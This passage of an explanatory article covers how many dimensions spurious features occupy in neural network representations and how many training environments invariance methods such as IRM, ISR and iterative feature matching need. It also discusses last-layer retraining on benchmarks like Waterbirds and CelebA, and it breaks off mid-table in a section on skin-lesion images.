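# How many dimensions spurious correlations occupy in learned representations, and what this implies for the number of training environments

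## What are spurious directions, and why does their number matter?

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. Most of the pictures labelled "butterfly" in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, also show flowers, and a network trained on them can come to rely on the flowers. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) mentions networks that were meant to recognize pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on metal tokens specific to each hospital. The flowers and the tokens are spurious features. Core features, such as the shape of the butterfly or the state of the lungs, predict the label wherever the task is the same.

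The word "spurious" is imprecise. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) avoids it because a feature caused by the label has a real link with the label, even if the strength of that link varies across environments. Most work on the standard benchmarks uses a looser sense, in which a feature is spurious if its link with the label can break.

A trained network can represent features like these as directions in a space of numbers, and how many directions the spurious ones occupy is an open question. The number matters because some methods for ignoring spurious features need training data from more separate sources than there are spurious directions.

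### Four benchmark datasets

Much of the evidence comes from a few datasets, especially Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of one set of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The label is "waterbird" for seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, and "landbird" for every other species. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear against ocean or lake and 95% of the landbirds against forest. A network could therefore classify about 95% of the training images correctly from the background alone.

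A group is one combination of label and spurious attribute, so Waterbirds has four groups. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land, 1,057 show waterbirds on water, 184 show landbirds on water, and 56 show waterbirds on land. (Kirichenko and colleagues give the same four sizes but list the groups in a different order, which would make landbirds on water the smallest group. Sagawa and colleagues and *Mind the GAP* (2024) both list waterbirds on land as the smallest.) In the validation and test images, each kind of bird appears about equally often on land and on water.

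Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It looks for the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over all $n$ training examples:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of the examples, so they hardly affect average accuracy. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

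Three other datasets recur in this literature:

- CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities' faces, 162,770 of them in the training set, and the task is to tell blond hair from dark. Gender is the spurious attribute, since only 1,387 of the training images show blond men.
- MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Negation words such as "never" tend to go with contradiction because of the way crowdworkers wrote the sentences, and only 1,521 of 206,175 training pairs combine a negation with entailment.
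- CivilComments holds about 448,000 comments from online forums, by the count in *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes* (2023), and the task is to tell toxic comments from neutral ones. Annotations mark whether a comment mentions any of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or Black, and pairing each identity with each label gives 16 overlapping groups.

ERM leaves a wide gap on all four. The CivilComments figures below come from Kirichenko and colleagues, the rest from Sagawa and colleagues.

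| Dataset | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| CivilComments | 92.1% | 55.6% |

Worst-group accuracy varies widely with training details. On Waterbirds, ERM reached 74.9% in Kirichenko and colleagues' runs, but only 6.7% when Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early. The size of any improvement over ERM therefore depends on which ERM result is used as the baseline.

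Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI each have one labelled spurious attribute, which is binary. Any count of spurious directions on these datasets therefore covers only that one attribute, which somebody chose beforehand.

### Representations, directions and projections

In a classification network, all the layers but the last turn the input into a vector of numbers, called the representation, and the last layer takes a weighted sum of those numbers. In ResNet-50, the usual image network for Waterbirds, the representation $h$ has 2,048 coordinates. With two labels, the last layer is equivalent to computing $w \cdot h + b$ and predicting "waterbird" if the result is positive.

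A direction is one weighted sum of the coordinates. A vector $u$ of length 1 specifies it, and $u \cdot h$ is the position of the representation along it. Suppose that a representation has only three coordinates, and that $u = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ encodes the background, with positive values for water and negative values for land. A picture of a gull at sea has the representation $h = (2, 1, 3)$. Then

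$$u \cdot h = 0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 + 0 \times 3 = 2.$$

The projection of $h$ onto $u$ is the part of $h$ that lies along $u$, which is $2u = (1.2, 1.6, 0)$. Subtracting it leaves $(0.8, -0.6, 3)$, whose position along $u$ is zero. Pasting the same gull onto a forest might give the representation $(-0.4, -2.2, 3)$. Its position along $u$ is $-2$, and subtracting its projection also leaves $(0.8, -0.6, 3)$. The last layer then receives the same input for both pictures, and the third coordinate still holds whatever it encodes about the gull. In a real network, the background and the gull may not separate this cleanly.

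Several directions span a subspace, which contains every weighted sum of them. The dimension of a subspace is the number of independent directions in it. The vectors $u$ and $v = (0, 0, 1)$ span a plane, and adding $(0.6, 0.8, 1)$ keeps the dimension at two because that vector is $u + v$.

To test whether a representation holds some attribute, researchers freeze the network and fit a linear classifier, called a linear probe, to predict the attribute from the network's representations of many inputs. If the probe does well on new inputs, the attribute is linearly readable, and the probe's weights give one direction that encodes it. The network's last layer has the same form as a probe, so researchers can also replace it with a new one fitted to the frozen representation.

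Which direction a linear classifier settles on depends on scale as well as on predictive value. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, work this out for the max-margin classifier, the one with the smallest weights among all those that separate the training data with a fixed margin. If one rescales every principal direction to have the same variance, the quantity that this classifier minimizes becomes

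$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k},$$

where $v_k$ is the weight on direction $k$ after rescaling and $\lambda_k$ is the variance along that direction before it. A direction with 25 times the variance is 25 times cheaper to use. Holstege and colleagues illustrate the effect on artificial data with one core coordinate, one spurious coordinate at five times the scale, and many coordinates of noise. The core coordinate separates the two labels almost perfectly and the spurious one agrees with the label only 90% of the time. ERM still leaned on the spurious coordinate and used the noise to fit the exceptions.

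### Effective rank

Real representations never lie exactly in a small subspace, since noise puts a little variance into every direction. Instead of the exact dimension, researchers report an effective rank, a measure of how many directions carry most of the variance. A common choice is the participation ratio, which Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, define from the variances $\lambda_i$ along the principal directions of the data:

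$$\gamma = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If $D$ directions have equal variance and the rest have none, $\gamma$ equals $D$. If the variances are 8, 1 and 1, then $\gamma = 100/66 \approx 1.5$, although the data fill three dimensions. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) instead uses the smallest number of components that reach a chosen share of the variance. In the same example, that number is one at a threshold of 80% and three at 95%. The effective rank of the same data can therefore be 1, 1.5 or 3, so a report of "one direction" means little without the formula and the threshold.

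Small samples bias the estimate downward. Part of the reason is that $n$ points, measured from their own average, span at most $n - 1$ dimensions, so the 56 waterbirds on land can span at most 55. But the bias appears even when the dimension is well below that limit. When Chun and colleagues measured how Llama 3, a language model with 4,096 coordinates per layer, represents 48 sentences, the usual estimate was well below their corrected one. This bias is a problem for counting spurious directions because it makes representations look simpler than they are.

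Even when the effective rank is low, directions outside the leading ones can also carry information. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) examines a speech network tuned to identify speakers. A probe could still recover phonetic information from the network's top layers, although that information accounted for a negligible share of their variance. A spurious feature could likewise occupy a direction with very little variance.

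### Readable, used and shifting directions

The "dimension of the spurious features" in a trained network can mean the number of directions of at least three kinds. Readable directions are those from which a probe can predict the spurious attribute. Used directions are those that affect the classifier's output. Shifting directions are those along which the average representation for a given label differs between environments. An environment is a source of training data, such as one hospital, with its own strength of correlation between the spurious features and the label.

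A toy network shows how much these can differ. Its representation has four coordinates: the shape of the bird, the blueness of the background, the ripples in the background, and the presence of a shoreline. Three photographers, A, B and C, supply the training data. The table gives the average of each coordinate over each photographer's waterbirds. The averages for landbirds have the opposite signs.

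| Coordinate | Predicts the background? | Weight in the last layer | Average for waterbirds (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird shape | No | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Blueness | Yes | 0 | 2, 1, 2 |
| Ripples | Yes | 0 | 2, 2, 1 |
| Shoreline | Yes | 3 | 2, 2, 2 |

The background can be read from three coordinates: shoreline, blueness and ripples. (The "No" for bird shape assumes that the probe's data mix birds and backgrounds evenly. On the skewed training images, a probe could guess the background from the bird.) The classifier uses only the shoreline, while only blueness and ripples shift between photographers. The number of spurious directions is therefore three, one or two, depending on whether we count those that reveal the background, those the classifier uses or those that shift. A waterbird in a forest, with shape 1 and shoreline $-2$, gets a score of $1 - 6 = -5$, and the network calls it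 a landbird. Removing every direction that differs between the three photographers would not fix this mistake, because the shoreline direction would remain.

Experiments on real networks have found that a probe can read information the network doesn't use and can miss information it does use. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image network that counts shapes. They copied the internal vector for one image patch from one picture's run into another's and checked whether the answer changed. In the final layers, a probe could predict the total count with over 90% accuracy from a patch containing a shape, yet copying that patch's vector had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, probes did poorly on such patches, yet copying one could flip the answer from 1 to 2. The task was artificial, with 1,000 simple images, and Huang and Chang swapped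 whole vectors rather than single directions. Their result shows that what a probe can read and what the network uses can differ, but not by how much on Waterbirds. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites similar work on language models, in which researchers deleted the information that a probe had found and saw that a probe's accuracy need not track how much the task depends on that information.

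Arithmetic limits two of the three counts before any experiment starts. A last layer for two labels computes a single weighted sum, so it uses exactly one direction, however many spurious features feed into that sum. For shifting directions the limit is the number of environments. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, collect the differences between environments in a matrix

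$$\mathcal{F} = \sum_{e<e'} (\mu^{(e)} - \mu^{(e')})(\mu^{(e)} - \mu^{(e')})^\top,$$

where, in their model, the vector $\mu^{(e)}$ describes how the spurious features move with the label in environment $e$. With $E$ environments this matrix has rank at most $E - 1$, because every difference is a combination of the $E - 1$ differences from the first environment. Two environments can reveal one direction at most, and the three photographers could not have revealed more than two. Zhou and colleagues warn that environments may differ strongly in some coordinates and still leave other spurious directions almost undisturbed.

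### The objection and the reply

Invariance learning is training that looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. Its best-known method is invariant risk minimization (IRM). The objection to invariance learning is that it may need too many environments. In a simple theoretical model with $d_s$ spurious dimensions, IRM is guaranteed to ignore them only if there are more than $d_s$ training environments. The toy network has three spurious dimensions and three photographers, so the guarantee would require at least one more photographer. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, call this requirement "prohibitive for realistic applications". A medical system may have training data from only a handful of hospitals, but if the images contain a thousand spurious dimensions, the guarantee would require at least 1,001. Chen and colleagues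 expect many more spurious dimensions than useful ones, and Rosenfeld and colleagues expect the same of complex data, but neither group's model determines the number. Chen and colleagues also propose a method for which the number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with $d_s$, so the objection is strongest against IRM and closely related methods.

The reply is that the number is small in practice, because a trained network has already compressed its input. Two images may differ in thousands of ways related to background, but if the representation holds all of that in two or three directions, three or four environments might be enough for a method that works on the representation. Supporters can point to the success of retraining only the last layer, a method that Kirichenko and colleagues say "largely reduces the issue of spurious correlations to a linear problem". Zhou and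 colleagues describe the spurious signals in Waterbirds and CelebA as low-dimensional. But a linear problem in 2,048 coordinates can still have hundreds of spurious directions. The theorems also count every direction whose link with the label might change in some future environment. In the toy network, that includes the shoreline, which a comparison of the three photographers would not have revealed.

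## Why does invariance learning need more environments when there are more spurious directions?

Each new training environment can show that a feature which looked reliable in the others is spurious. In the simplest model, each environment exposes about one spurious direction, so invariance learning needs about as many environments as there are spurious dimensions. This applies to methods that compare average features across environments. Methods that also compare variances can need far fewer, but they rely on stronger assumptions about how environments differ.

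### IRM's objective

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduces the idea with pictures of cows and camels. In one country 80% of the cows stand on green pasture, and in another 90% do. If camels stand on sand as often as cows stand on pasture in each country, and the two animals are equally common, the odds that an animal on a green background is a cow are 4 to 1 in the first country and 9 to 1 in the second. The best way to predict the animal from the background therefore differs between the countries, although the best way to predict it from its shape can be the same in both.

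IRM splits a predictor into a function $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. If $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e.$$

The constraint means that no other classifier on the same features does better than $w$ in any training environment. Each constraint contains an optimization problem of its own, which makes the whole hard to solve. The practical version, IRMv1, therefore fixes $w$ at 1 and minimizes

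$$\sum_e \left( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda D_e^2 \right),$$

where $D_e$ is the slope of the loss in environment $e$ as $w$ moves away from 1, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if a slight rescaling of the predictor's output would not lower the loss in any environment.

### A direction that only looks invariant

Rosenfeld and colleagues worked out how many environments this objective needs in a linear Gaussian model. The label $y$ is $1$ or $-1$, and

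$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_s \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I), \qquad x = A z_c + B z_s.$$

Here $z_c$ holds the core features and $z_s$ the $d_s$ spurious ones. The mean $\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$ are the same in every environment, while $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e^2$ depend on the environment. The learner receives the label, the environment and $x$, a linear mixture of $z_c$ and $z_s$ that loses no information. Each coordinate of $x$ may combine core and spurious features. The model assumes unlimited data from each environment, so any failure comes from too few environments rather than too few examples.

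Consider one spurious feature $s = p \cdot z_s$, where $p$ has length 1. Given the label, $s$ has mean $y\,(p \cdot \mu_e)$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$. The best classifier then gives $s$ the weight

$$\frac{2\, p \cdot \mu_e}{\sigma_e^2}.$$

The feature satisfies IRM's constraint if this weight is the same in every environment, which means that $p \cdot \mu_e = c\,\sigma_e^2$ for some constant $c$. Dividing by $c$ gives $E$ linear equations, one per environment, in the $d_s$ coordinates of $p/c$. If $E \le d_s$ and the means are linearly independent, these equations have a solution. Because $s$ is independent of the core features given the label, a predictor can use both without breaking the constraint. Adding $s$ lowers the training loss, so the minimum of IRM's objective uses spurious features.

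Suppose that chest X-rays have two spurious coordinates ($d_s = 2$), the visibility of a metal token and the contrast of the image, both with variance 1. Pneumonia cases average $(3, 1)$ at hospital P and $(1, 3)$ at hospital Q, and healthy cases have the opposite signs. The best weight for the token alone is 6 at P and 2 at Q, and for contrast alone it is 2 at P and 6 at Q, so neither coordinate satisfies the constraint. Their sum does, because the two means have the same projection on $(1, 1)$. The sum has mean $4y$ and variance 2 at both hospitals, so its best weight is 4 at both. A classifier that used only the sum would be right 99.8% of the time at P and Q, but 0.2% of the time at a new hospital where pneumonia cases averaged $(-3, -1)$.

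Adding hospital R, where pneumonia cases average $(0, 1)$, rules out the direction $(1, 1)$, because the sum has mean $y$ at R and its best weight there is 1 instead of 4. No other nonzero direction satisfies the constraint at all three hospitals. A direction $(a, b)$ has equal projections at P and Q only if $3a + b = a + 3b$, so $a = b$. Matching R as well requires $4a = a$, so $a = b = 0$.

When the variances are equal, a direction looks invariant if all the environment means have the same projection on it, so that they lie in a flat surface perpendicular to it. Two points in a plane always lie on a line, and three points in space always lie on a plane. In general, $d_s$ means in $d_s$ dimensions always leave at least one such direction, and ruling out all of them takes $d_s + 1$ means in general position. Position matters because if R had averaged $(2, 2)$, it would have been on the line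 through P and Q, and the direction perpendicular to that line would still have looked invariant.

### How firm is the count?

For linear $\Phi$, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that with more than $d_s$ environments, and under conditions that rule out coincidences among the means and variances, every solution that satisfies the constraint and has any predictive power ignores the spurious features. They also prove that with $d_s$ or fewer environments and linearly independent means, some solution that satisfies the constraint uses spurious features and has a lower loss than the best core-only predictor. If the spurious signal is strong enough, a predictor that uses no core features can also satisfy the constraint and make fewer training errors than the core-only predictor.

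The exact threshold can be one higher than $d_s + 1$ when the variances differ, because a single feature can mix core and spurious coordinates. Suppose one core coordinate $z_c$ has mean $y$ and variance 1 in both environments, and the only spurious coordinate $z_s$ has mean $y$ and variance 1 in the first environment and mean $4y$ and variance 6 in the second. The feature $2z_c + z_s$ then has mean $3y$ and variance 5 in the first, and mean $6y$ and variance 10 in the second. Its best weight is $6/5$ in both, and it predicts the label better than $z_c$ does, so two environments are not enough to rule out the one spurious dimension. The condition on the variances in Rosenfeld and colleagues' proof excludes this case, but no set of exactly $d_s + 1$ environments can meet that condition. One more environment is generally enough, so the required number still grows linearly with $d_s$.

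Rosenfeld and colleagues also simulated the model with three core and six spurious dimensions. A predictor could reach 71.9% accuracy using only the core features, and 99.8% using the spurious ones as long as the test data resembled the training data. With up to six environments, IRM mostly behaved like ERM and failed badly when the spurious correlations were reversed, though it occasionally succeeded with exactly six. With more than six, it came close to the core-only predictor. IRM often ended up at the ERM solution without careful tuning of the penalty and learning rate.

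Arjovsky and colleagues had earlier given a larger count, of about $d - r + d/r$ environments for $d$ observed coordinates and a $\Phi$ of rank $r$. For ten coordinates, five of them core, that is seven. They called this result pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. One experiment used handwritten digits in red or green, with a colour that agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. Colour is a single binary attribute here, so $d_s + 1$ would also give two environments. Their artificial regression problem is better evidence that the count is pessimistic. It had ten spurious coordinates and only three environments, and IRM still recovered the right weights far more accurately than ERM. Those environments differed in the amount of noise, which changes the best weights on all the spurious features together.

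Outside the linear Gaussian model, extra environments may not help at all. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath and colleagues (2021) reduced the coloured digits to two bits. The core bit agreed with the label 90% of the time in every environment, while the spurious bit agreed 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in another. IRM with a linear classifier chose a predictor that used the spurious bit. When that bit's agreement fell to 10%, the predictor's loss was 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the truly invariant predictor. They also prove that this kind of failure can persist with infinitely many training environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues found a similar problem when the mixture is nonlinear: a predictor can nearly satisfy IRM's penalty and match the core-only predictor on almost all the training data, yet still act like ERM in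 any environment far enough from the training ones. Applying the $d_s + 1$ rule to a trained network therefore assumes that its representation is close to a linear mixture.

### Comparing averages directly

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, replaced IRM's difficult optimization with a direct calculation, called ISR-Mean:

1. In each environment, average the inputs that have label 1. In the model, this average is $\bar x_e = A\mu_c + B\mu_e$.
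2. Find the principal directions of the $E$ averages, measured from their common centre.
3. Keep the directions along which the averages do not vary. With enough environments there are as many of these as there are core dimensions.
4. Project all the data onto those directions and fit an ordinary linear classifier.

The core term cancels when one average is subtracted from another:

$$\bar x_e - \bar x_{e'} = B(\mu_e - \mu_{e'}).$$

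Every difference between the environments' means therefore lies in the spurious subspace. As with Zhou and colleagues' matrix, $E$ environments expose at most $E - 1$ directions, so exposing all $d_s$ takes at least $d_s + 1$ environments. Wang and colleagues prove that $d_s + 1$ environments are enough if no environment's mean is a weighted average of the others, with negative weights allowed. ISR-Mean needs no condition on the variances.

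If we add a core coordinate to the three-hospital example, and it averages 2 for pneumonia cases at every hospital, the averages become $(2, 3, 1)$ at P, $(2, 1, 3)$ at Q and $(2, 0, 1)$ at R. P minus Q is $(0, 2, -2)$ and P minus R is $(0, 3, 0)$. These differences span both spurious coordinates, so removing the directions they span leaves only the core coordinate. With P and Q alone, ISR-Mean cannot separate the core direction from $(0, 1, 1)$, the direction that satisfied IRM's constraint.

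A task with more classes has more averages to compare. Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, extended the method to $k$ classes under the name ISR-Multiclass. Each class contributes $E - 1$ differences, so the requirement becomes $k(E - 1) \ge d_s$, or

$$E \ge \left\lceil \frac{d_s}{k} \right\rceil + 1.$$

With 1,000 spurious dimensions and ten classes, 101 environments are enough instead of 1,001. For two classes, the formula gives about half of $d_s$. The earlier count is higher because the original model makes the two class means mirror images, so the averages for label $-1$ add no new information. The saving depends on the class averages shifting in different directions between environments. If moving from one hospital to another shifted the average of every diagnosis by the same amount, ten classes would reveal no more spurious directions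 than one class would.

### Comparing covariances

ISR-Cov, also from Wang and colleagues, breaks the link with $d_s$ altogether. Given the label, the covariance of the inputs in environment $e$ is $\sigma_c^2 AA^\top + \sigma_e^2 BB^\top$. Subtracting one environment's covariance from another's cancels the core part:

$$\Sigma_1 - \Sigma_2 = (\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2)\, BB^\top.$$

The matrix $BB^\top$ has rank $d_s$, so a single subtraction identifies the whole spurious subspace. Two environments are enough for any $d_s$ if their spurious variances differ.

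This works because, in the model, the variance of every spurious feature changes by the same factor. Suppose one core coordinate and two spurious ones, the token and contrast, all have variance 1 at hospital P. If both spurious variances are 4 at hospital Q, the difference between the covariances has diagonal entries 0, 3 and 3, which identifies both spurious coordinates. If only the token's variance is 4 at Q, the entries are 0, 3 and 0, and the difference doesn't identify contrast as spurious.

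Chen and colleagues drop the common factor and model each environment's spurious covariance as an arbitrary matrix plus a random one, $G_e G_e^\top$, where the entries of $G_e$ are independent Gaussian draws. ERM and IRM still have no guarantee with $d_s$ or fewer environments. Subtracting two covariances still works, since the difference between two such random matrices almost surely has full rank. But they call this trick "extremely brittle", because it relies on the exact data model and does not extend to other settings.

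Their alternative, iterative feature matching, divides the environments into separate batches and uses a new batch in each round. In each round, it finds the largest set of directions in which the features, given the label, have the same covariance in every environment of the batch, and discards the rest. Core directions always match, so they are kept. Some spurious directions may match by accident, but with high probability at least about half of those remaining do not. An accidental match in one batch is unlikely to recur in the next, so every round needs new environments. Halving 1,000 spurious dimensions until none is left takes about ten rounds, and in general the number of rounds is on the order of $\log d_s$. The number of environments per round is constant apart from further logarithmic factors.

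| Method | Environments needed | How the environments must differ |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | More than $d_s$ | Class averages differ in $d_s$ independent directions |
| ISR-Mean | $d_s + 1$ | Class averages differ in $d_s$ independent directions |
| ISR-Multiclass | $\lceil d_s/k \rceil + 1$ | Class averages differ, in different directions for different classes |
| Iterative feature matching | On the order of $\log d_s$ | Spurious covariances differ at random |
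| ISR-Cov | 2 | One common factor scales all spurious variances |

All the methods except IRM also require the core features to have the same distribution given the label in every environment, or at least the same average or covariance. IRM requires only that the relation between features and label stay constant. If one hospital admits sicker pneumonia patients than another, the true signs of disease will differ between the two, and a method that compares averages would treat those signs as spurious.

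### Tests on artificial data

In *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021), Aubin, Słowik and colleagues designed small problems for checking such claims. The standard setting has five core dimensions, five spurious dimensions and 10,000 examples per environment. They shuffle the spurious coordinates between examples in the test data, so only a predictor that ignores these coordinates reaches the lowest error. Their Example 3 is almost exactly Rosenfeld and colleagues' model with equal variances. On this example, IRMv1 approached the ideal predictor at about six environments, which is $d_s + 1$.

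Wang and colleagues ran their methods on the same problems with two to ten environments, repeating each experiment 50 times. On Example 3, ISR-Mean matched the ideal predictor with more than five environments, while IRMv1 needed more than that. ISR-Cov cannot work on Example 3, where the variances are equal, so they built a variant with unequal spurious variances, on which ISR-Cov matched the ideal predictor with two or more environments. These results confirm the algebra with finite data, but the data came from the model that the theorems assume. The same is true of Chen and colleagues' Gaussian test, which had 32 spurious dimensions and at most 15 environments. In that test, feature matching needed far fewer environments than ERM or IRM.

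Aubin and colleagues' Example 2, an artificial version of the cows and camels, has five background coordinates but only one spurious direction, because grass raises all five together and sand lowers all five together. The environments differ only in how often each animal appears and how often it has its usual background. Both ISR methods reached the ideal predictor with few environments. IRMv1 still got between 42% and 50% of the test examples wrong with three environments, which is more than the count requires for one spurious direction. The core features in this problem are a hundred times smaller than the background ones, so a predictor needs very large weights to use them.

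## What does retraining only the last layer reveal about spurious features?

The claim that $d_s$ is small in trained networks rests partly on the success of last-layer retraining. Freezing a trained network and fitting only a new last layer, or head, to suitable data often removes most of the harm from a spurious feature. This is good evidence that a linear classifier can recover the core features from the representation. It is very little evidence about the number of spurious directions, because fitting a head to enough suitable data can remove its dependence on a thousand of them as well as on one.

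### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues call their method deep feature reweighting (DFR). It has five steps:

1. Train a network on all the training data with ERM, without using group labels.
2. Discard the head and freeze everything else. Compute the representations of a held-out set whose groups are known.
3. Draw a group-balanced subset of the held-out set: keep the whole smallest group and take an equally large random sample from each of the others.
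4. Rescale each coordinate to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and fit a new head to the subset by logistic regression with an L1 penalty.
5. Repeat the draw and the fit ten times and average the weights.

For labels $y_i = \pm 1$ and representations $h_i$, the fit minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot h_i + b)}\right) + \lambda \sum_k |w_k|.$$

The first term is the ordinary loss of a linear classifier. The second penalizes the absolute size of every weight, which drives many weights to exactly zero. The penalty's strength, $\lambda$, is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues chose it by fitting on half of the held-out data and checking worst-group accuracy on the other half. The penalty helps because the balanced sets are small. On Waterbirds, there are only about 500 images for fitting 2,048 weights. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy after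 retraining from 87.7% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 86.0% to 88.3% on CelebA.

| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, DFR | Average, ERM | Average, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages weight each group by its share of the training data, so they fall when the head stops using a cue that works on most training examples. Group DRO trains the whole network to minimize the loss on the worst group and needs group labels for all the training data. It reached 91.4%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9% on the same four datasets, so DFR was ahead on two and behind on the other two.

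### Core features in networks that seem to ignore them

DFR can work only if the frozen network already represents the core features. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this on Waterbirds by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. They trained networks on several versions of the data, including one in which every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land.

| Training images | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
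|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% of the time | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained without any pictures of waterbirds on land. It did worse than chance on its worst group, yet it recognized birds on grey almost as well as a network trained only on birds on grey. These networks still had their original last layers, so the old weights on the bird features were already usable. The network failed on its worst group because the background affected the output more than the bird did. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's output for a picture was close to the output for the bird alone plus the output for the background alone, a pattern they call logit additivity. The results were similar when the task was to name the background and the bird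 was the spurious feature. A network trained with a 100% correlation scored 36.1% on its worst group, and 92.7% once the birds were removed.

Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on data without the minority groups, then retrained only the last layer on a balanced set that included them. Worst-group accuracy rose from 31.9% to 89.9% on Waterbirds, from 21.7% to 89.0% on CelebA, and from 8.4% to 66.5% on CivilComments.

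In a follow-up paper, *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used DFR to compare the representations that different training methods learn. Before retraining the last layer, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 90.6% for group DRO and 68.8% for ERM. After retraining, it was 90.0% for group DRO and 91.1% for ERM. No method they tried beat ERM by more than one or two points on any dataset after both had their last layers retrained. Group DRO's original advantage therefore came mostly from better last-layer weights for features that ERM also learns.

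Izmailov and colleagues also fitted heads to predict the spurious attribute. On a Waterbirds network, such a head predicted the background with about 91% accuracy in its worst group, roughly as well as a head could predict the bird type. DFR retrains only the head, so it leaves all of this information in the representation. Training on the target data did not reliably remove the spurious information either. Gender became harder to predict during training in many of the CelebA networks, but the background on Waterbirds showed no consistent trend.

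Waterbirds is also weak evidence about what training does to spurious features, because most of the bird features that DFR finds there come from earlier training on other pictures. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with only a new last layer trained on Waterbirds, reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 92.9% after full training on Waterbirds. For ConvNext Large, a bigger network trained on a larger version of ImageNet whose classes include many of the bird species, the figures were 94.0% and 94.3%. When Kirichenko and colleagues started from random weights instead, DFR reached only 53.9% on Waterbirds, which has fewer than 5,000 training images, but 85.0% on CelebA, which has over 160,000.

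### Where a new head is not enough

A new head cannot use features the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with Dominoes, a set of artificial images with two halves. The top half is the spurious feature and shows a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half is the core feature and shows a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck, depending on the version. When the two halves were perfectly correlated in training, ERM used only the top and scored 0% on the worst group in all three versions. A new head recovered high accuracy on the digits and clothes but not on the vehicles, which are the hardest to learn. When 1% of the training images broke the correlation, the new head came close to the best achievable accuracy even on vehicles.

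A control experiment makes the success on clothes less impressive. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on the top halves alone, then fitted a new last layer to classify the bottom halves. Its accuracy was 92.5% on digits, 92.1% on clothes and 61.4% on vehicles. When the correlation was perfect, networks trained on both halves did no better than this on clothes or vehicles, but they reached 99% on digits. Features for telling 0 from 1 are apparently enough to tell a coat from a dress, so only the digit version shows that the network learned the core feature even though it didn't need it.

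The gains are smaller on ImageNet. Networks trained on it tend to classify by texture. Researchers measure this by shape bias, the share of decisions that follow shape when a picture combines the shape of one object with the texture of another. An ordinary ResNet-50 has a shape bias of 21.4%. Fitting a new last layer to stylized ImageNet, a copy of the dataset with the original textures removed, raised it to 34.0%, while training the whole network on the stylized images gave 81.4%. The new last layer also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures from 76.0% to 65.1%. On pictures with randomly swapped backgrounds, retraining the last layer reduced the share of predictions that matched the background instead of the object only from 14.8% to 11.2%.

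*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applies DFR to a harder test, medical photographs of skin lesions. Coloured patches appear on the skin in 46% of the benign training images and in none of the malignant ones. Le et al. pasted patches onto malignant images to fill the missing group in the held-out and test data.

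| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
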